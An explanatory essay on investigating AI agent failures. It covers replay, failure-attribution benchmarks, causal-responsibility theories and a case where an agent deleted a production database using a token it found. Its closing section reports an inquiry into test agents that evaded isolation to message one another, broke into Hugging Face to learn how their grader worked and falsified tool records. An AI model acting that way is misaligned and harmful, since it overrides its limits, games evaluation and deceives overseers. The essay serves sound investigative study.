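In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the total loss, so there is no good answer to which step caused the failure. Even when one step stood out, the method was imprecise. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeating the whole procedure, it picked the same step only 28% of the time. They found it more reliable to identify the point of no return, after which they could be confident that the agent had less than a 15% chance of success.

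A deletion, unlike a failed bug fix, does its harm in one act, but that act may have become more likely gradually, as the agent found a token, misread a name and settled on a plan. An investigator who restores the run just before the deletion will miss this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of failures in long runs, found that the step people pick as decisive often comes after the wrong belief has entered a plan or fact sheet. In most of the failed runs, restarting from a nearby checkpoint would only have repeated the faulty plan. The investigator should therefore find where the mistaken belief first appears in the history and restore the run to a point before it.

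### Asking a model to read the transcript

Because replay takes a lot of compute, most tools for automated failure attribution have a language model read the transcript and identify the decisive error, usually defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one example, the decisive error occurred when an agent compared a retrieved table of film rankings with another list and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which led it to report five shared films instead of six.

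The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. Shah quotes a best accuracy of about 14% for naming the exact step, but that figure is out of date. Three studies from 2026 give better ones:

- Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted recent models.
- Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, first had a model map which steps used information from earlier ones, and then had it trace how suspicious steps affected the result.
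- Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, trained a small network to recognise the decisive step from a larger model's internal activity.

| Method | Runs tested | Exact step correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Zheng and colleagues) | Who&When, short runs | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Zheng and colleagues) | Who&When, long runs | 39.3% |
| DeFA (Deng and colleagues) | Who&When, all 184 runs | 52.7% |
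| ReCast (Jin and colleagues) | Who&When, short runs | 45.4% |
| ReCast (Jin and colleagues) | Who&When, long runs | 33.3% |

Jin and colleagues also tried picking steps at random, which scored 16% on the short runs and 6% on the long ones. The old 14% was close to guessing on short runs. Current methods are far better but still pick the wrong step about half the time, and the 39.3% appears to be 11 correct answers out of 28. DeFA came within three steps of the labelled error in 72% of runs, which may be close enough for an investigator to choose where to start a replay.

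These scores measure agreement with labels, which are also judgments. Shen and colleagues instead compared the judgments of four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, with the results of replaying the agent's runs. At 66% of the steps that the models marked as the first mistake, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop in that chance. The two newest models also found a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded. A human annotator marked a mistake in only 1 of 10 successful runs, but the chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested from that person's labels.

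The 7 in 188 figure looks worse than it is, because replay often can't identify the exact step either. The 66% is also uncertain, because Shen and colleagues typically ran only 16 continuations on each side of a marked step. With so few, a true drop from 40% to 30% would look like no drop about a third of the time. Even so, the results are strong evidence against treating a model's reading of a transcript as a finding about cause.

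A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026), in *DataTrace*, planted faults in data systems and recorded what each model inspected before naming a cause. One fault was an out-of-date exchange rate that made a revenue figure $3 million too low without raising an error. On average, seven commercial models named the right cause 48% of the time. In about 18% of those correct answers, the model had looked at less than half of the evidence connecting the cause to the symptom.

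Transcript reading is better suited to narrower questions, such as where the agent got an account number or which policy it was following. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of tracing in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, and they distinguish it from working out what inside the model caused the action. Their system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model. At PocketOS, such a trace could have pointed to the file where the agent found the token, and an investigator could have opened the file to check.

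A model can also investigate a failure by running code. The system in *Verifying the Verifiers* runs programs and tests in an isolated environment to judge why a coding agent failed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best version's agreement with human annotators was 0.83, compared with 0.93 among the annotators themselves. Weaker models tended to blame the agent's own failures on defects in the task.

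### Failures made by injection

Human labels are slow to produce and open to dispute, so researchers have begun to create failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark, contains 12,326 such failures from 26 sets of tasks involving text, images or video. To make each one, researchers replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and injected an error there. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), they did this by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at that step, then let the run continue. The label is the step where they injected the error.

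Scores on these failures are much higher. DeFA identified the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text runs, using the same underlying model that scored 52.7% on Who&When. ReCast reached 91.4% after training on part of the new benchmark. Some of the gain comes from an easier test, since random picking scores 26% there, but the injected errors are also easy to spot.

Xu and Gao used a simple classifier that scores each step by its words and can't compare one step with another. In the two agent systems that record the agent's reasoning, it found the faulty step in 95% and 100% of runs. In one run, an agent announced that a book was ready to be placed when it had not found one. A careful reader would notice that this contradicted an earlier step, but the classifier identified the error without access to that step.

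In one of the two systems, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped immediately after the injected error in 310 of 311 runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but they had learned to look for the place where the reasoning stopped. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while the scores of models without that training fell by at most nine.

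Natural failures seem to lack some of these clues. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes the two kinds, a similar classifier found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of injected errors and 54.5% of natural ones. These differences may partly reflect the type of task, because all the coding failures in the test were injected, while most failures in tool-use tasks were natural. Among tool-use failures alone, the classifier's gap shrank to 12.5 points and could have been due to chance.

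Xu and Gao therefore ran a larger test on 468 tool-use failures, comparing a classifier that read each step's words with one that saw only the step's position, length and format. The classifier that read the words did better on injected errors (64% against 45%) but not on natural ones (58% against 63%). So a company choosing a tool to investigate real incidents should give more weight to its accuracy on natural failures, even though the labels for those failures are less certain.

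### Whether the restored run matches the original

A replay is informative only if the restored run starts from the same conditions as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether restored runs meet this requirement. They replaced the model with a fixed script, so that differences between runs could not come from a model's choices. In their environment, tool calls failed at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other. They saved snapshots at 24 points and used digital fingerprints to check that the restored copies were identical. They then let the copies continue and compared them with one another and with the live run.

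| Comparison | Points that differed, 5% failure rate | Points that differed, 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, with the random stream's position restored | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

A program usually takes its random numbers from a long sequence fixed by a starting value, called a seed. By the time of each snapshot, the live run had used part of that sequence, but the snapshot did not record how much. The restored copies had the right seed but started from the beginning of the sequence, so different tool calls failed than in the live run. The copies agreed with one another because they all had the same fault. An investigator who only compared two copies with each other would have approved the restoration.

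Comparing final results would not have revealed the problem either, because the script retried each failed call and its final grade was the same in every condition. But if a real agent's backup failed in the original run and succeeded in the replay, and the agent then deleted the old copy in both, the data would be permanently lost only in the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how often such differences change a model's behavior.

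The researchers also avoided the mismatch by re-running the recorded steps from the start, which reproduced the live run at all 24 points. In a second environment, restoring a copied database file had no effect at first because the program kept using an older version in memory. There was no error message, and the researchers noticed only because they had compared the data before and after.

They propose that anyone who explains an agent's behavior by replay should publish a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored runs match the original. They found no such certificates in the replay methods they reviewed. Shah's tool is designed to report how often replayed actions match the original ones, but the paper gives no figure.

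How closely a restored run must match the original depends on the claim. In exact replay, the restored run repeats the original in every detail if the random numbers are the same. An investigator needs this to say that a particular run would have ended differently if its backup call had succeeded. In distributional replay, individual runs may differ, but each outcome occurs about as often as it would from the original starting point. That is enough to claim that deleting a planted message cuts refunds from 40% to 1%.

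Exact replay may be impossible when the model runs on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical requests with the same seed. They could compare four pairs of answers, and none matched. On servers they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Four pairs are too few to estimate how often answers differ, but enough to show that a seed can't be relied on without testing.

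Distributional replay is hard to certify after an incident because there is only one original run to compare with. The investigator can check the restored state by re-executing the recorded commands, as Shen and colleagues did, and then run a control set of replays with no changes. Suppose only 3 of 100 unchanged replays end in the deletion. The original deletion may have been bad luck, or the restored state may be missing something, and the investigator can't tell which from the count. If removing a suspected cause then lowered the count to zero, the difference could easily be chance.

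### Replaying an irreversible loss

The replay has to run against a mock-up, because an investigator can't let an agent delete a live database 100 times, and after a permanent loss the original may no longer exist. In the PocketOS case, the mock-up would have to delete volumes immediately, as Railway's API did at the time.

The mock-up can take its answers from the logs only for requests the agent actually made. If the agent looks up the volume's name in a replay but didn't in the original run, the investigator has to decide what the lookup returns. The agent might stop if the answer is "production" but continue if it is ambiguous. The investigator should record every invented answer and repeat the replays with plausible alternatives to see whether the result changes.

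The people involved can't be replayed. If a user approved a deletion after a one-line warning, nobody can find out what that user would have done after a longer one. Asking the user now won't help much, because they know what happened. Another person or a model could play the user, but the result would depend on the substitute. It is often better to stop each replay when it reaches a human decision and report how often the agent asked for approval and what it told the user.

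Providers also update hosted models and eventually retire them. Replaying the incident with a successor, which Shah calls a policy intervention, shows what a different model would have done. The investigator should therefore run the replays while the provider still offers the version named in the log, even if other parts of the investigation have to wait.

Finally, the investigator has to decide whether to change the history, the state or both. Suppose an agent wrongly notes that a volume belongs to staging, deletes the volume's backup, and later deletes the volume. If the investigator restores the run to a point between the two deletions and corrects only the note, the replay shows what a correctly informed agent would do with the backup already gone. It doesn't show what would have happened without the mistake, because a correctly informed agent might never have deleted the backup. To find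 that out, the investigator has to restore the run to a point before the agent wrote the note, or correct the note and restore the backup.

The damaged state can itself have a large effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct version before each one, but 36.5% when the agents continued from their own earlier work.

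## Dividing responsibility when causes interact

An investigator can replay a run with different combinations of the suspected causes present or absent, and learn how often each combination leads to the loss. Those rates don't determine how much of the loss is due to each cause, because the effect of one cause may depend on another. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to solve this problem, usually starting from cases in which the but-for test fails.

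### Where the but-for test fails

At PocketOS, four conditions each pass the but-for test as causes of Crane's two days without his data: the agent's request, the token's power to delete, the API's lack of a delay, and the backups' storage in the same volume as the data. Under this test, each is a complete cause, and none ranks above the others.

In other cases, no cause passes the test. Suppose a company's nightly purge deletes every folder that anyone has marked as obsolete, and an agent and an employee both mark the same folder by mistake. The purge would have deleted the folder with either mark alone, so neither mark passes, although they were the only mistakes. This is overdetermination, in which the causes were more than enough to produce the loss.

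Pre-emption occurs when one cause produces a harm before another can. Suppose an agent deletes a table at 14:00 that a scheduled job would have deleted at 15:00. Because the table would have been lost anyway, the agent's action fails the but-for test, even though the agent deleted the table. In *Causation* (2016), a survey of the concept in law and philosophy, Wright and Puppe maintain that such cases are not rare.

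The loss could be described more exactly, as the destruction of the table at 14:00. The agent would then count as a cause, because without it nothing would have happened at 14:00. Wright and Puppe object that this method can turn anything into a cause. If the description of an injury includes the victim's hat, the hat becomes necessary for the injury. There must be a separate reason to include the time, such as somebody needing the table between 14:00 and 15:00. Adding the time also doesn't help with the two marks, since the purge would have run at the same moment with either mark alone. A pre-empting cause can even delay the loss. In a well-known example, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and another, unaware of the poison, empties the canteen. The traveller dies of thirst, possibly later than the poison would have killed him.

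### A necessary part of a sufficient set

The legal scholar Richard Wright built a different test, known as NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), on earlier work by Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) sets out the test in steps. The investigator finds a set of conditions that all actually held and were together sufficient for the loss, then removes the candidate cause from it. If the remaining conditions are no longer sufficient, the candidate was a cause.

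At PocketOS, all four conditions form one sufficient set, and each is necessary to it. In the folder case, the agent's mark and the purge form a sufficient set without the employee's mark, and the agent's mark is necessary to that set. The same is true with the two marks swapped, so both are causes. In the table case, the agent's request was enough to destroy the table at 14:00. The scheduled job was not a cause, because there was no table to destroy at 15:00.

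The word "sufficient" is hard to pin down. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses a woman who drinks poisoned tea and is shot dead before the poison works. Drinking lethal poison seems sufficient for death, which would make the poison a cause. Wright answers that the set of conditions must also include her being alive when the poison took effect, which she wasn't. But Halpern points out that adding this condition doesn't make death any more certain, because she dies either way. It is also unclear where to stop adding conditions, since the set might need to include that she had no immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote.

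Wright and Puppe reply by distinguishing two meanings of sufficiency: guaranteeing an outcome, and completing the process that produces it. Only the second makes something a cause. The poison guaranteed she would be dead within hours, but the process by which poison kills never finished. The test also gives the right answer for the scheduled job, which guaranteed the table would be gone by the evening but never deleted it. An investigator can't apply the test without knowing how the loss came about.

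### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote a definition that requires an explicit model. The model lists variables, such as whether the agent sent a request, and gives a rule for how each depends on the others. Something is then a cause of the loss if it meets these conditions:

1. It happened, and so did the loss.
2. Under some contingency, meaning a supposed change to other variables or none at all, the loss would depend on it.
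3. Under that contingency, the loss still happens when the candidate cause is present, even if the investigator holds the steps between the cause and the loss at their actual values.
4. It contains nothing superfluous. A request sent on a Friday is not the cause if the day made no difference.

The four PocketOS conditions count as causes without supposing that anything else was different. For the folder, we have to suppose that the employee did not mark it. The folder's fate then depends on the agent's mark, so that mark is a cause. By the same argument, the employee's mark is also a cause.

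The result in the table case depends on which variables the model includes. If it has only three (the agent sends a request, the job runs, the table is gone), the agent and the job both count as causes. The model also needs a variable for whether the job itself removed a table. To test the job, the investigator supposes that the agent had sent nothing and, as the third condition allows, holds the new variable at its actual value, "no". The table then survives even though the job ran, so the job is not a cause, but the agent still is.

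That extra variable corresponds to a record an investigator can look for, such as a 15:00 log entry from the job showing that the table does not exist. Halpern compares such a record to evidence of which side a bullet entered from when two people fired. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern also formalized NESS and found that it agreed with the Halpern-Pearl definition on every example in the original paper. Both definitions need the same variable to handle pre-emption, so whether that record exists matters more to an investigator than which definition is used.

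Missing safeguards cause trouble for both definitions. In Halpern's example, a hospital patient stays ill because his doctor forgot to treat him, but the 99 other doctors didn't treat him either. Anyone in a company could in principle have copied a database before an agent deleted it. Halpern ranks situations by how normal they are and allows only contingencies at least as normal as what happened. It is normal for the person in charge of backups to make one, but not for the receptionist. Halpern admits that somebody could choose a ranking that makes any causal claim false. In the abstract of a 2024 paper listed on PhilArchive, the philosopher Enno Fischer makes the related point that such definitions are viable in law only if suitable models of the cases are available.

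### Degrees of responsibility

These definitions only sort things into causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, added a number, the degree of responsibility:

$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the loss depends on the cause. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1, because any of them could have reversed the result by switching. If the vote is 11–0, five others would have to switch before one supporter's vote could change the result, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

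| Candidate cause | But-for test | NESS and Halpern-Pearl | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four PocketOS conditions | Passes | Cause | 1 |
| Each of the two marks on the folder | Fails | Cause | 1/2 |
| The agent that deleted the table at 14:00 | Fails | Cause | 1 or 1/2 |
| The job scheduled for 15:00 | Fails | Not a cause | 0 |

The agent in the table case scores either 1 or 1/2, depending on which contingencies the investigator allows. If the investigator may suppose that the job ran but left the table alone, no other change is needed and the agent scores 1. If that is too far-fetched, the investigator has to suppose that the job didn't run, which is one change, and the agent scores 1/2.

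The degree of responsibility also depends on which alternative actions the model includes. Halpern illustrates this with two polluters, and the same reasoning applies to a disk. Suppose the disk has 14 GB free, an agent writes 15 GB and a nightly export writes 13 GB. The agent's degree of responsibility is 1, because the export alone would have fitted. If the agent could only have written everything or nothing, the export is not a cause. If the agent could also have written 4 GB, the export is a cause with degree 1/2, because it would have made the difference in that case. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) suggests that it might be better to think of causes as factors that contribute to an outcome, which would presumably include the export whatever the agent's options were.

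The degrees at PocketOS add up to 4, so they are not shares. Halpern calls the formula naive and mentions alternatives, such as halving the score for each change needed. Still, the formula has some support as a description of how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. A modified version of the formula was better at predicting how participants assigned responsibility to group members than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far each member's count was from the right answer.

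### When the percentages add up to 168%

In each example so far, the investigator knew what every combination of causes would have done. More often, the investigator has only rates, from replays or from comparing many companies. The following invented risks of losing a database within a year illustrate this case.

| | Tight permissions | Loose permissions |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 2% | 6% |
| Agent | 10% | 50% |

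Among companies with both an agent and loose permissions, removing the agent would cut the risk from 50% to 6%, so the agent's attributable fraction is 44/50, or 88%. Tightening the permissions would cut the risk from 50% to 10%, so the attributable fraction for loose permissions is 40/50, or 80%. The two fractions add up to 168%.

Both figures are correct. In 100 such companies, 50 lose a database. Removing the agents would prevent 44 of the losses and tightening the permissions would prevent 40, but many of these are the same losses. If an investigator scales the fractions down to total 100%, they no longer show the share of losses that each change would prevent.

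The agent and loose permissions together add 48 percentage points to the base risk of 2%. The agent alone adds 8 and loose permissions alone add 4. The other 36 points are the interaction, which appears only when both are present. Removing the agent would therefore lower the risk by 44 points, and removing the loose permissions would lower it by 40. Both figures include the interaction, so their sum, 84, exceeds 48 by 36.

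The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the 48 points among the causes without counting any point twice. Each cause's share is its average contribution when the causes are added one at a time, in every possible order.

| Order of adding | Points added by the agent | Points added by loose permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent first | 8 | 40 |
| Permissions first | 44 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 26 | 22 |

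With two causes, this amounts to splitting the interaction equally, so each gets 18 points on top of what it adds alone.

The figures 44, 8 and 26 all come from the same four risks, so more data would make the estimates of those risks more precise but couldn't show which figure is the agent's true contribution. A company with loose permissions that is considering removing its agent needs the 44, and a company with tight permissions that is considering adopting one needs the 8. The 26 is useful for dividing a fixed bill between whoever supplied the agent and whoever set the permissions. They would first have to agree that each should bear half of the joint effect, which is a view about fairness that neither can prove from the logs.

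The size of the interaction also depends on how we expect risks to combine. If they add, the two factors together should produce a risk of 14%, which is 36 points below the actual risk. If they multiply, the expected risk is 30%, because the agent multiplies the base risk by five and loose permissions multiply it by three. The gap is then only 20 points.

Even with the exact risks, an investigator can't tell how many losses needed both factors. Assume that neither factor ever prevents a loss. The 50 losses might include 40 that needed both factors and four for which either would have been enough. They might instead include 36 that needed both and none for which either would have been enough. The risks are the same in both cases. To find out which kind of loss a particular company suffered, the investigator needs that company's own records.

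Shapley values also depend on how the investigator lists the causes. Suppose a deletion needed an agent's request, a powerful token and an API with no delay. If the investigator lists all three separately, each gets a third of the responsibility. Combining the token and the missing delay under "loose permissions" raises the agent's share to half, even though the event is the same. The investigator should therefore settle the list before calculating the shares.

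### Shapley values for the steps of a run

The same calculation can divide responsibility for a failure among an agent's own steps. Shah's replay tool resamples different sets of steps and measures how often the run fails for each set. These failure rates give each step's contributions, which the calculation then averages.

In Shah's artificial run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, the tool assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and about 0 to a third. The total was 0.909, close to the theoretical 0.91, which implies that each of the two steps goes wrong in 30% of fresh attempts. The exact answer would therefore be 0.455 each. Removing one step's error while keeping the other's would lower the failure rate by 0.7, so doing this for each step in turn would give a total of 1.4, a smaller version of the 168% problem.

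The method assumes that two steps that fail together should split responsibility equally, so even a correct calculation can't show that this split is right. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly. Four candidate causes have 16 combinations, but 20 have more than a million, and each combination needs many replays. Shah's tool therefore samples random orders up to a fixed limit and reports a confidence interval for each value.

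### What "primary cause" means

Researchers who blame both climate and people for the megafauna extinctions face the same choice about how to summarize the causes. The extinctions resemble the four conditions at PocketOS if neither cause would have been enough alone, but they are a case of pre-emption if people killed off populations that would have died out anyway.

Suppose a change in climate reduces a species from 10,000 animals to 2,000, and hunters kill the rest, with no births in the meantime. If the 2,000 could have survived without hunting, and the original 10,000 could have survived the same hunting, both causes were necessary for the extinction. Two researchers could agree on all of this and still disagree about the primary cause, with one choosing climate because it caused 80% of the deaths and the other choosing hunting because it killed the last animals.

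The 2,000 survivors might have recovered if nobody had hunted them, but if they were too few to recover, hunting only brought the extinction forward. The earlier droughts that Madagascar's animals survived are better evidence of which is true than knowing who killed the last of them.

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought there was no scientific basis for singling out one of an event's necessary conditions as its cause. According to Wright and Puppe, his view was that people choose whichever condition suits their purpose. Halpern describes a drunk 18-year-old who dies in a car crash. A road engineer may blame the sharp bend, a politician the legal drinking age, and a psychologist a recent break-up. Each choice could help prevent a different set of deaths.

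An investigator who calls a cause "primary" therefore needs to state the measure used. For example, the investigator could write that removing the agent would have reduced the risk more than any other single change, a claim that others can check. Some of the disagreement over the extinctions may also come from different uses of "primary". Stewart and colleagues sorted papers by the main cause each one named, so two papers that agreed about every event could have been put in different groups.

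### How people assign causation to AI

People who read an investigator's report have their own ideas about causation. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on these ideas with participants from the UK and the US. Each participant read a story in which a user's conversation with an AI system led to the hacking of hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated how much each party caused the losses, from 0 to 100, and separately rated blame and how foreseeable the outcome was. They also estimated how likely the outcome would have been without each party.

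The table gives the average causation ratings from three of the experiments. The effect size is the difference between the AI's and the user's average ratings, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Story (participants) | AI | User | Developer | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack (50) | 80 | 42 | – | 0.78 |
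| User orders the hacking (54) | 62 | 82 | – | 0.52 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack (56) | 80 | 51 | – | 0.69 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking (52) | 78 | 48 | – | 0.58 |
| User orders the hacking, developer had ignored a known risk (81) | 54 | 86 | 78 | 1.11 |
| User asks for money, developer had skipped safety tests (78) | 73 | 38 | 82 | 1.23 |

The second experiment recruited 159 people, but its three groups add up to 162, so at least one of the published counts is wrong. The last two effect sizes appear to use a different standard deviation from the others, so they are only roughly comparable with them.

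The causal ratings depended on more than whether the losses would have happened anyway. When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses about equally unlikely without the user (24 out of 100) and without the AI (22), yet they rated the user as much more of a cause. Whoever decided on the hacking got the higher rating. When that was the AI, it made little difference whether it had also chosen the goal.

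Another experiment, with 160 participants, swapped the roles so the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. When the AI ordered the hacking, participants rated the human at 84 and the AI at 56, with an effect size of 0.67. When the AI asked only for money, the ratings were 93 and 27. The published effect size for that difference, 0.28, can't be right because the reported test statistic implies about 1.8. In the original version, a human who gave the same vague instruction scored 51. People evidently hold a human more responsible than an AI for the same role in the same events.

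In the last two rows of the table, participants rated the developer about as high as whoever decided on the hacking, and neither difference was statistically significant. Including the developer in the story seemed to reduce the causation participants attributed to the user, but not to the AI. When the user had asked only for money, the user's rating fell from 51 to 38, while the AI's did not change significantly. Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence against the idea that no human seems responsible when an AI acts autonomously.

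The final experiment, also with 160 participants, divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, much like the division between model and harness. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool at 78, the model at 69 and the user at 25. The difference between the tool and the model was small (effect size 0.34). The user's rating was half what it had been when the story described the AI as a single system, although the user's actions were the same.

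That comparison and the one with the developer are both weaker than they look, because each compares a new group of participants with people from the earlier experiment, who were about eight years younger on average, and the stories also differed in other details. In the version with a careless developer, for example, the user also left the AI unsupervised to go shopping. If anything, that should have raised the user's rating, so the fall is still notable. All five experiments also used one story about theft, and people may judge an accidental deletion differently.

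The ratings are evidence of how readers react, not of who caused a loss. They still give investigators a practical reason to word reports carefully, because a report that lists the model, the harness and the developer separately may make the user seem less involved than one that refers only to "the AI".

### Contribution, blame, duty and prevention

Wright and Puppe recommend using causal language only for what produced an injury, and deciding separately who should be held responsible for it. In the table case, the agent destroyed the table. Whether the agent's owner should pay for a table that was about to disappear anyway is a question of liability, though people often confuse it with the but-for test. The rules that courts use to allocate losses come later.

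Blame depends partly on what a person knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given their beliefs before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10.

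Suppose an administrator creates a token that an agent later uses to delete a database. The deletion required the token, so creating it has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the administrator thought there was a 5% chance that the token allowed deletion, the degree of blame is at most 0.05. One could argue for using a higher probability in the same calculation, because a careful administrator would have read the documentation and known. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken, so the degree of blame is not a complete moral judgment.

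Responsibility can also be divided according to who could have prevented the loss. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that responsibility lies with whoever receives a request and is free to refuse it, with ultimate responsibility falling on the agent's owner. A harness can refuse to carry out what a model proposes, and a service can refuse what a harness sends. In the PocketOS case, this view would point to Cursor, which passed on the delete request, to Railway, which accepted it, and ultimately to Crane's company.

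The principle is a good way to find where somebody could have stopped a loss. It doesn't measure how much each party contributed, and being able to refuse a request doesn't by itself create a duty to refuse it. Burgess notes that a service's terms may make its users responsible for using it safely. The contracts, job descriptions and laws in force at the time are better evidence of who had a duty. Somebody can also neglect a duty without contributing to the loss. If an employee never ran the required backup tests but the backups worked, the missing tests did not cause the loss.

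## Reporting a finding and meeting a standard of proof

After finishing the tests, an investigator has to report a finding to people with different training and interests. These people may disagree about the same evidence, as extinction researchers have for decades.

### Why people who share evidence disagree

Extinction researchers in different fields tend to favour different causes. In *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate*, Stewart and colleagues found that 31% of papers in Quaternary science, which covers the last 2.6 million years, favour climate and 15% favour humans. In ecology, 36% favour humans and 17% favour climate. In archaeology, 58% of papers name no main cause, perhaps because archaeologists are more aware of the gaps in the record or are asking other questions.

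The team also mapped which papers cite which, and used an algorithm to sort them into seven clusters of papers that cite one another heavily. They then used a statistical model to test whether a paper's discipline, the cause it favoured, and the co-author group most of its writers belonged to each predicted its cluster. All three did, though the strength of each varied between clusters.

This is good evidence that researchers mostly cite people who resemble them, but weaker evidence of bias, because the clusters also follow geography, which was not one of the three predictors. Specialists on Siberian mammoths have good reason to cite one another. If climate did more damage in Siberia than elsewhere, they would also tend to agree about the cause, even without bias.

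The review has better evidence that the separation does harm. Some global analyses used fossil data with errors that archaeologists could have caught. Most of the argument over kill sites took place in archaeology journals, and after decades the two sides still disagree on how many sites the overkill hypothesis predicts. Stewart is not neutral either, since he led the 2021 study that linked North American declines to climate, but he and his colleagues published their list of papers, so critics can recount them.

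People who investigate agents also come from different professions. A model developer knows the prompts best, a security engineer the permissions and a lawyer the contracts, and each may stop at the first fault they recognise.

### Committing to a test in advance

An investigator can avoid some of these problems by writing down predictions before opening the logs and giving a dated copy to somebody outside the team. Suppose an agent is suspected of deleting a table after an ambiguous instruction. The investigator might predict that the harness log contains a request to delete the table, and that a clearer instruction would at least halve the deletions in replay. If deletions fall by only a tenth, the written prediction prevents anyone from redefining that result as a success.

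A prediction helps to test an explanation only if another explanation predicts a different result. The investigator should name the strongest rival explanation, such as a scheduled clean-up job, and ask somebody from another profession to argue for it. That person needs access to the original records, because an extract prepared by the main team may omit whatever the team thought irrelevant.

The finding should also state what evidence would change it, such as a second deletion request sent with the same token a minute earlier. Readers who disagree then know what to look for. Investigators should report discoveries they didn't predict too, labelled as ideas they formed after seeing the data.

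### An outside inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They published their results in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

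| What the investigators had | What limited it |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' written reasoning | Most lacked a little of the agent's activity, and in about 7% the agent had falsified some tool records |
| More than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged | Agents also communicated in other places |
| Interviews with nine OpenAI researchers | The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request data |
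| Free use of the GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyse the records | About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model |
| Permission to publish | OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public |

The investigators inferred the agents' motives mainly from what the agents wrote before they acted. Many had already worked out that their tasks were impossible as specified, so a stolen answer would have been of little use. Their messages before the attack were largely about fooling the program that scored their work. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, and less to steal answers.

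This inference is reasonable because the reasoning came before the attack. The agents also readily falsified the records of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning. The inference about motive would be stronger if, in a replay, agents that already knew how the scoring worked left Hugging Face alone. The investigators could not run such a test on the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

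The choice of transcripts also mattered. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't show how the other agents behaved. OpenAI later added a larger set, chosen by whether an agent had used the main message board, and the investigators revised their report substantially. To check the new set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the set for the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the set included the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor can use the same check on any collection of logs.

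Three people could not read all the material, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. One copy missed a large amount of data when drawing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model also tended to accept an agent's own view of its behavior. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have caught one.

The agreement with OpenAI excluded several questions, including how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how effective the company's safeguards were. At OpenAI's request, the inquiry did cover whether the hacking tasks had contributed, and METR answered that impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat. That is plausible, but because the safeguards were excluded, the inquiry can't show how much of the break-in better containment would have prevented.

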